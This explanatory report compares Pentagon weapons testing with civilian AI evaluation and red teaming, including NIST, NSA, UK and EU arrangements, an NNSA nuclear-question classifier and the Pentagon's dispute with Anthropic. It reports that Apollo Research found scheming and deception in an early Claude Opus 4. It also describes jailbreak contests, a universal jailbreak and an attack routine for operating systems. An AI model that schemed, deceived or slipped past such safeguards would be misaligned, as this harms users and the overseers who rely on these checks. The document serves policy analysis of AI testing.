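The table compares the Pentagon's test office with five civilian arrangements. One of the five gives a defence agency, the NSA, access to civilian models.

| Tester | Access | Independence | Publication | Power over release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon test office | Through law and contracts | Outside the programme, reports to Congress | Partly public | Can delay full production of major weapons |
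| US AI testing centre | Voluntary, before and after release | Government body, now informally reporting to the White House | Has stopped | None |
| NIST's evaluation platform | Developers submit models | Neutral host, using data from others | Public leaderboard | None |
| NSA assessments | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Same official helps set the standard and applies it | Classified | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Government body | Publishes many findings | None |
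| European Commission | Can demand it | Also enforces the law | Must protect companies' secrets | Can restrict or withdraw a model after launch |

The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

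According to NIST, the centre's agreements with leading AI companies let it examine models before and after release, and waive the terms of service that would forbid its staff to attack the models. It shares the results confidentially with the companies so that they can improve their safeguards. The centre also chairs a national security task force whose members include the Pentagon and the NSA. Defence specialists therefore contribute directly to testing civilian models, though their expertise in weapons and hacking differs from the Pentagon's system of operational tests.

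The US centre for AI safety looks much less independent than the military's testers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes it as having $10 million a year and no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. The Pentagon's test director is also a presidential appointee, but must by law report to Congress, which makes a bad result harder to hide.

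NIST launched a separate evaluation platform in July 2026. Outside organisations supply unpublished data, and developers submit models to be scored on them. The platform began with three tests and results from only one model, and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks and datasets. NIST keeps the data hidden so that developers can't train on them (NIST, 2026), much as military testers withhold their independent test set. Machine-learning researchers have long used hidden test data, so this similarity doesn't show that NIST took the idea from the Pentagon. The agency's face-recognition tests, which grew out of an Army programme, are a better documented case of transfer from defence.

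The NSA's role comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Under the order, national security officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed the threshold. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access to those models before releasing them to selected partners. The law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, notes that the order disclaims any power to require a licence or clearance. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it.

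The NSA has graded commercial products before, under the Orange Book. Those criteria were public, so vendors and researchers could dispute them, but few people can examine the new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both helps to set the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres already working for the government assess the standard. One of the centres it suggests belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which also supplies analysts to the Pentagon's test office. Under this proposal, civilian AI would have something closer to the military's independent check, although the agencies would still make the final decision.

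Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press. It is part of the government's science and technology department and also depends on companies for access. NIST notes that the two bodies have worked together on tests. The British institute can publish a worrying result, which may persuade a company to wait, but it has no legal power to make it wait.

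The European Commission has the strongest legal position. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company can release a model without waiting for an evaluation, so the Commission's main power applies after release, whereas the Pentagon test director's applies before. The Act excludes systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use, but it covers a model on general sale even if an army also buys it.

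### The military model has shrunk

The Pentagon's test office has become a less convincing example to copy. On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or that the law didn't require, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
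| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per civilian post still rose from about three (265 ÷ 89) to nearly six after the staff cuts (173 ÷ 30). By January 2026 it had fallen to nearly four (173 ÷ 45). These ratios are rough because the posts include administrators but not military staff.

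Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. Work on a support contract also stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. The staff's opinions don't prove that any weapon was tested less well, and they have an interest in the size of their office, but GAO agreed that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity.

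The Pentagon's broader aim is to deliver weapons faster, and in November 2025 the defence secretary ordered less test oversight as part of that plan. GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. Programme officials often blame delays on problems that testing uncovers, but GAO's earlier work had found that many of those problems began with unrealistic plans. Testing revealed them late, and less testing could leave soldiers to discover them.

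A separate office runs Responsible AI, the Pentagon's policy for making AI safe and trustworthy. It has also had staffing trouble, and by February 2026 had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, found that the office had problems with both its workforce and collaboration between departments. A council meant to coordinate the policy didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026, while the defence secretary was pressing for faster adoption under a January 2026 strategy.

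GAO also surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the answers. Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI policy. Four hadn't identified any operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. Ten cases can't represent the department's 378 or more AI uses, but they show that a detailed policy doesn't guarantee that a project applies it.

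Britain relies more on approval within the defence ministry. JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, makes senior officers in each major part of the ministry responsible for applying it. Projects with greater ethical risks need approval from more senior people, much as under the Pentagon's rules for accepting hazards. This makes projects accountable to someone, but it doesn't provide an outside tester who must report to the legislature.

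### Why civilians rarely see the results

A good operational test produces a list of conditions in which a system fails. If hospitals and the army fly the same drone, the list might show that its neural network misses wires at dusk in freezing rain. Hospitals would want to know this, but an enemy could use it to decide where to string wires. The Pentagon therefore has a reason to classify the results that would be most useful to civilians.

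Keeping test data hidden doesn't require keeping the results secret. If military testers published their pictures, developers could train on them and the next test would be worthless. The testers could publish only the scores, as NIST's platform does, but even a score for each type of weather might reveal too much about a weapon.

Ownership is a second obstacle. Under the Pentagon's manual, test organisations should help write contract terms that give them access to a developer's training data, models and training methods. The company may still own all of these, and permission to examine them for a military test doesn't let the government pass them to a civilian regulator or a rival's customer. Sometimes the military can't see them either. An Air Force respondent told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot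 Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A Marine Corps respondent said tools for applying the Responsible AI policy weren't available on classified systems.

Armed forces could publish some test methods without revealing a weapon's weaknesses. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises 22 practices that experts from the United States, China, India and Europe agreed on after nearly two years of discussion. The experts recommended that governments publish parts of their testing processes and coordinate them with civilian standards. They were not negotiating for their governments, so their agreement doesn't commit any armed force to publishing anything.

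Government buyers also fail to pass on lessons that are not secret. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, because their policies didn't require it, so they had little to add to a website the government had planned for sharing such lessons. GAO gave contract terms on data rights and testing as examples of what they could have shared. A veterans' hospital buying an AI system might have to work out for itself how to get access to the training data, even if a Pentagon office had negotiated a suitable clause the year before. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

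## What did AI red teaming take from the military?

AI laboratories took the name "red teaming" and the basic idea of a friendly attacker. Both reached them mainly through computer security, where US military and intelligence agencies had paid for much of the early work. An Air Force panel pointed out in 1972 that attackers' failure to break into a system does not show that it is secure, and the same limitation applies to AI red teaming.

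### From war games to tiger teams

The US military helped to popularise red teams during the Cold War by having designated "enemy" teams challenge its strategies and defences, according to WTOP (2026), a Washington news station that cites the World Economic Forum. This evidence is thin because it comes from a recent summary, not a document from the period. The idea of an official opponent is much older. *Friendly Fire* (2015), a Foreign Policy Research Institute review of a book on red teaming, traces it to the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the 13th century to argue against proposed saints.

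Commanders did not always want a realistic enemy. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2003), a commentary on Pentagon war games, complained that most red teams were officers assigned for a single exercise, who fought much like an American force. The few who fought like the enemy were unpopular with senior officers because the results were unpredictable. In Millennium Challenge, a large war game in 2002, the red team's commander sank 16 American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and carried on. By November 2003 the Pentagon had again ordered the armed forces to use honest red teams.

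Attacks on computers began in the 1960s. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the RAND Corporation, working for the government, had tried by 1967 to get around the security controls of early time-sharing computers. *What Is a Cyber Warrior?* (Slayton, 2021) describes how intelligence organisations then sent "tiger teams" to break into several of the most advanced systems of the day, and how the teams always succeeded.

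The Air Force panel that proposed the security kernel had a low opinion of tiger teams as a way to test security. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), objected that the result depends heavily on who is on the team. Fixing the flaws a team finds gives no assurance that it found them all. If a team failed to get in, the panel added, the security of the system would be unknown.

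### The route to AI laboratories

An Air Force report from 1974 and a lecture from 1984 show the military work reaching civilian computer scientists. The report examined Multics, a time-sharing system that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints it with a commentary. The report described how an attacker could plant a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions. The compiler would then put the backdoor back every time someone rebuilt the system from clean text. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this attack famous in the 1984 lecture and credited an Air Force critique of Multics for the idea.

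The second document concerns technique. The System Development Corporation, a RAND spin-off that had programmed the US air-defence network, developed a routine for attacking operating systems:

1. Study how the system controls access.
2. List flaws it might have, using flaws already known in other systems as a guide.
3. Test each suspected flaw, on paper or on the machine.
4. Ask whether each confirmed flaw is one of a family, and look for the others.

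Students at the University of Michigan used this method to break into their university's computer. In *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues recommended the exercise for its educational value as well as its results.

The move from military to commercial use is harder to document. By the 1990s, security firms were selling attacks of this kind, called penetration tests, to ordinary companies. Hunt (2012), in *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar*, calls the Department of Defense the driving force behind the development of sophisticated penetration methods, but that judgement doesn't cover how the methods reached the market. Former military and intelligence staff probably brought some of them there. Civilian practice also influences the military. Slayton notes that the Pentagon employs civilian contractors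 for cyber operations and has used a civilian scheme of job descriptions to build its own workforce.

The last step, from computer security to AI laboratories, is better documented for some companies than for others. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. Its 2025 report, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, classifies attacks by their "tactics, techniques and procedures", a phrase security companies took from the armed forces. For most laboratories, the only account is the outline history in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*.

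AI models can now do the tiger teams' work. In June 2026 a US official confirmed that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the model broke into almost all of the systems within hours. If that is accurate, friendly attackers succeed about as often as they did in 1972. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists told the government in a letter that Mythos was good at this work, but not uniquely so.

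### A military exercise and an AI red team compared

The table describes common practice, and there are exceptions to every row.

| | Military exercise | AI red team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who commissions it | The command or agency that owns the plan or network | The company that built the model |
| Independence | A separate team, often under the same senior commander | Employees, contractors or invited outsiders |
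| Adversary | A particular enemy, with its likely methods and resources | Anyone who might misuse the model, and sometimes ordinary users |
| Scope | The whole organisation, including the people who should notice an attack | The model, sometimes with its filters and the product around it |
| What counts as failure | The attackers reach their target, or nobody detects them | The model produces something that a reviewer judges harmful |
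| After a finding | Superiors can order a fix | The company decides |

In both of the first two rows, the owner usually orders the attack and receives the result. Outsiders sometimes take part in AI red teaming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes tests of an early version by Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation. Apollo found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic changed the model before release and published the advice, but Apollo could not have stopped the release.

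Military and AI red teaming differ more in how they define failure. An attacker who copies a secret file has succeeded, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks on language models for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and their reviewers often disagreed about which attacks had worked. Two teams whose reviewers have different standards could therefore report different failure rates for the same model.

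AI red teams also differ a good deal from one another. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) compared published exercises and found no agreement on their purpose, what to attack, who should take part or what should follow. A company can truthfully report that it red-teamed a model after anything from an afternoon's work by two employees to a month's work by a hundred specialists.

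As for the last row, military superiors can order a fix, but they have not always done so. Slayton describes a long effort to give computer specialists the authority to make fighting units repair their networks. Attacking and detecting intruders gained prestige as a form of warfare, while installing updates and managing passwords remained low-status support work, so the military also had trouble turning findings into repairs.

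President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to give the government their red-team test results. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government direct industry for national defence. It didn't set a passing score or let officials block a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rule. The EU's AI Act, a civilian law, now requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models.

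### The Pentagon's test of medical chatbots

In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's AI office piloted crowdsourced red teaming. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that more than 200 people took part, including clinicians and health-care analysts from the agency, the armed services and the military's medical university. They compared three popular language models and, according to Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025), tested each in two roles, summarising clinicians' notes and giving medical advice.

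In the first role, a participant might check whether a summary left out a patient's penicillin allergy. In the second, a participant might describe the same chest pain twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and see whether the advice changed. A doctor is much better able than a security specialist to recognise the danger in either case.

The exercise produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases, or about four per participant. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of conversations, since 800 findings would be 40% of 2,000 conversations but only 2% of 40,000. The total also counts a missing allergy the same as an oddly worded sentence, and it may include the same fault several times if more than one person reported it.

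According to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, the Pentagon planned to turn the results into datasets it could reuse to test other companies' tools. Officials could then ask later models the same questions and compare the scores. The Pentagon would have to keep the questions from developers, as its operational testers do with their own data. Someone also still has to decide how many dangerous summaries are too many. DefenseScoop reported that the pilot was meant to complement the Pentagon's efforts to adopt generative AI faster.

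The method came from civilian life. Humane Intelligence, the technology nonprofit that conducted the exercise for the Pentagon, had helped to organise a public contest at the DEF CON hacking convention in 2023, where thousands of visitors attacked language models. The AI field had borrowed the term "red team" from the armed forces, and the Pentagon was now using it in its newer AI sense.

### A classifier for dangerous nuclear questions

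Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, used knowledge that no private company could legally assemble for itself. A tester needs that knowledge to tell whether a chatbot has revealed weapon secrets.

NNSA specialists began to red-team Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), they worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. After a year, the two sides built a defence together. Anthropic describes the steps:

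1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic.
2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test questions, so that it didn't have to hand over users' conversations.
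4. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the right answers, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the test.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test included more than 300 questions.

All the errors were harmful questions that the classifier missed. They made up 3.8% of the whole test and 5.2% of the harmful questions, so about 73% of the test questions must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). Of the 300 questions, that makes about 220 harmful and only about 80 harmless. The classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

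A perfect score on 80 harmless questions is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80 (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). In real use, nearly all conversations are harmless. If ten out of 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were dangerous, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 100 would mark a dangerous conversation.

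By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, and it raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations in which people were only discussing them. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Anthropic hasn't said how often this happened.

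The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red teamers, who were sending dangerous prompts as a routine test and didn't know the classifier was running. This was closer to a military exercise than most AI red teaming is, because it tested whether the organisation would notice an attack. But staff who write prompts to look dangerous are easier to catch than an adversary who spreads innocent-looking questions over several weeks.

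Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar tools with the NNSA. Axios also reported this as a plan in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). There is no good evidence yet that another company has built a classifier from Anthropic's approach.

The work depended on both Anthropic and the government wanting to continue. According to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, President Trump told federal agencies in 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Energy Department began reviewing its contracts with the company. The classifier can keep running without the NNSA, but Anthropic can't lawfully replace the specialists who know which new questions are a concern.

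### Did the laboratories leave out the risk thresholds?

Khlaaf and West think the changed vocabulary is a symptom of a larger problem: AI laboratories test their models before society has decided how much harm from AI it will tolerate.

Their model is Chauncey Starr's work on nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk of everyday life. The design target was far lower, at one in 100 million. In a country of 100 million people, the limit would allow 10,000 deaths a year and the target would allow one. (The passage from Starr that Khlaaf and West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher and must be a slip in one figure or the other.)

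Starr also held that in a democracy, engineers should only estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies now do both. A company writes its own safety framework, chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. Khlaaf and West object to claims that a model will not, for example, "undermine" safety measures or cause a "catastrophe", because nobody has defined or quantified these words.

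They contrast this with safety integrity levels, a scale that engineers use for protective equipment such as an emergency shut-off valve. At level 1 the equipment may fail up to once in 10 times it is needed, and at level 4 no more than once in 10,000. An engineer can test a valve against such a limit, but a red team that gets 40 harmful answers from a chatbot has no comparable limit for judging whether 40 is too many.

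Khlaaf and West worry most about military buyers, who may read that a model has a "safety case" and has passed "red teaming" and assume that it meets the standards those terms imply in defence. Khlaaf and West would use the older term "stress testing" for finding faults at the edges of a system's abilities, and would tie the tests to a particular use.

### How much of the criticism holds up?

Defenders of the laboratories can reply that a general-purpose model has no single specification. Unlike a shut-off valve, which has one job, the same model may write a poem, correct a computer program and summarise a patient's notes. Nobody can list every harmful thing it might be asked to do, so it makes sense to let inventive people look for the ones that designers missed. Khlaaf and West would answer that this is a reason not to approve such a model without specifying its use. The medical pilot partly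 supports them, because choosing two uses gave clinicians something specific to judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon both set safety thresholds when it buys AI and red-team it before use.

Failure rates also mean less when someone is trying to cause the failure. Suppose a chatbot's filter lets through one dangerous request in 2,000, which would put it at level 3 on the engineers' scale. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who makes 2,000 different attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A threshold for deliberate misuse would therefore have to include the attacker's skill, time and number of attempts. Starr's limits don't cover this, because they were designed for accidents.

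Another reply is that adversarial search finds real faults, and there is strong evidence for this. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. Only about one in 30 succeeded, but that was more than 60,000 working attacks that developers could study.

Such a search may not show that a model is safe, even if it finds nothing. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic invited people to attack a model protected by filters. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that would unlock answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. Anthropic then opened a public test of a later version, which refused fewer harmless requests. Within days, four of 339 participants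 had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so the first group may not have missed anything. Even so, the results are consistent with the doubts Anderson's panel had about such searches.

Red teams can estimate how many flaws they missed. If two teams work separately and each finds 20 flaws, four of which are the same, then the second team found a fifth of the flaws the first team found. If it also found a fifth of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total, and about 64 remain undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

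Khlaaf and West are right that the laboratories use "safety case" without a publicly agreed limit on harm. Some laboratories do set thresholds, but these are based on what a model can do. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic chose that threshold itself, and the threshold doesn't specify how many deaths would be acceptable.

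Their argument is weaker for red teaming, because the military version never had such a threshold to lose. The tiger teams of 1970 tried to break into systems, and nobody calculated how many break-ins were tolerable. The term's meaning was also unsettled in defence before AI laboratories adopted it. A review published by NDU Press (2017), the Pentagon's university publisher, questioned the definition in Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*.

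Borrowed words could plausibly mislead military buyers, but Khlaaf and West don't document an official who approved a system for that reason. The Pentagon has also knowingly adopted the newer meaning. Khlaaf and West themselves criticise its generative AI task force for evaluating models' general capabilities instead of applying established military safety practice.

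## What happens to safety practices when the military buys commercial AI models?

The developer does most of the safety work before the sale, and the military then decides which of the developer's limits to accept. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to make AI suppliers permit every lawful use of their models, and it excluded Anthropic, which refused. The Pentagon was also ordered to improve testing and security. There is little evidence yet that any of this has changed the models civilians use.

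### Safeguards that come with the model

The Air Force could demand fault trees for Minuteman while engineers were still designing the missile, but the Pentagon buys large language models that developers have already trained, mainly for civilian customers. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, through the targeting software Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. If 1% of the targets on such a list were wrong, human reviewers would have about ten errors to catch in a day.

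A ruling from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon describes the company's safeguards in unusual detail. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection:

1. Training that makes the model more likely to follow human values and intentions.
2. Monitoring that detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene.
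3. A usage policy, in which customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes.

Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, in which the second and third layers are weaker. The monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and couldn't see how the military was using the model. The developer's main safeguard during use is therefore probably the model's training.

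Before a new Claude model enters military use, cloud companies and the Pentagon add their own tests, checking its security and trying it on prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise these tests, so they are a form of independent testing, although the ruling mentions no pass mark.

### Four agreements with few public terms

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. OpenAI had received an agreement with the same maximum value in June, and Google and xAI received theirs in July.

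These agreements were smaller at the start than their ceilings suggest. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed only about $2 million, 1% of the maximum, to prototypes for military and administrative tasks. It used an "other transaction", a type of agreement exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The usual rules on inspection and acceptance don't automatically apply, so the buyer has to negotiate any tests it wants. The Pentagon's announcements didn't include terms on testing, so outsiders can't tell from them what the four companies had to prove.

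### Speed as a condition of purchase

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the whole department. Four of the orders in the document, which the Department of War (2026) issued as a memorandum, affect safety:

1. The AI office must arrange for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and make this a "primary procurement criterion".
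2. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute.
3. Officials must put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by about 8 July.
4. The AI office must set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, because Hegseth wanted no models with ideological tuning.

Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers such as testing and contracting "operational risks".

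The board can't waive the law that requires operational testing of major weapons. But a chatbot subscription is unlikely to count as a major weapons programme, so most of the chatbot's testing probably depends on policies the board can waive.

Thirty days may be enough to test a model for one job. Suppose the army wants 95% confidence that a model makes a serious mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 summaries of intelligence reports. Testers would need to see about 3,000 summaries in a row without one. At ten minutes each, expert checks would take 500 hours, which is about a month's work for three people. Testing the model for 50 jobs in the same month would take more than 150 people, and they would have to start again when the next model came out. Automated checks would save time, but someone would first have to show that they were accurate.

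Delay has drawbacks too. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who spent four hours on government systems doing what they could do in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build AI agents, so faster delivery of new models alone wouldn't close the gap.

The Pentagon also concentrated authority over AI under one official. In August 2025 its AI office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and moved under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Michael was also responsible for setting up the Barrier Removal Board. He therefore oversaw the office that buys the models, the pace of deployment and the waiving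 of test rules. The independent test office for weapons exists to avoid this kind of arrangement.

### The June memorandum and the defence act

President Trump extended the policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for rapid adoption of models from several suppliers and for assurance that they are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Agencies must make sure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

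Preventing a developer from altering a model overnight is sound testing practice, because after a change the military's test results would no longer describe the model its staff were using. But a developer that discovered a dangerous fault couldn't switch the model off without the government's help.

Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

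Kane and Chaudhry rightly object that Trump provided no money for assurance. They also object that he didn't make any office responsible for it, but the memorandum does assign some of the work. The Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, for the White House to review before any publication. Trump also told agencies to offer companies joint red-team exercises, and to plan a test range for AI if Congress funds it.

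Congress had already required some similar work in the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The Pentagon must write security rules for AI suppliers, covering dangers such as theft, tampering and poisoned training data. It must also have a team assess the department's AI models, with a common framework due by June 2027. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties because they are set by statute. But if the Pentagon meets its 30-day target, it could put more than a year's worth of new models into service before the framework exists.

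### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

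Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He was also concerned that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't foreseen, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

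The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should govern how it uses its tools, and that no company should have a veto. Michael told the court that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. A commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop it.

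On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months to do so. The same day Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

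Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won most of its claims in California on 27 August and lost in Washington, D.C., on 25 September. The table draws on the California order and on two news reports of the D.C. ruling, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

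| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 2010 law on sabotage of military computer systems | 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fear that Anthropic would alter Claude | No real basis in the evidence | Reasonable |
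| Procedure | Denied Anthropic a hearing beforehand | Gave Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |

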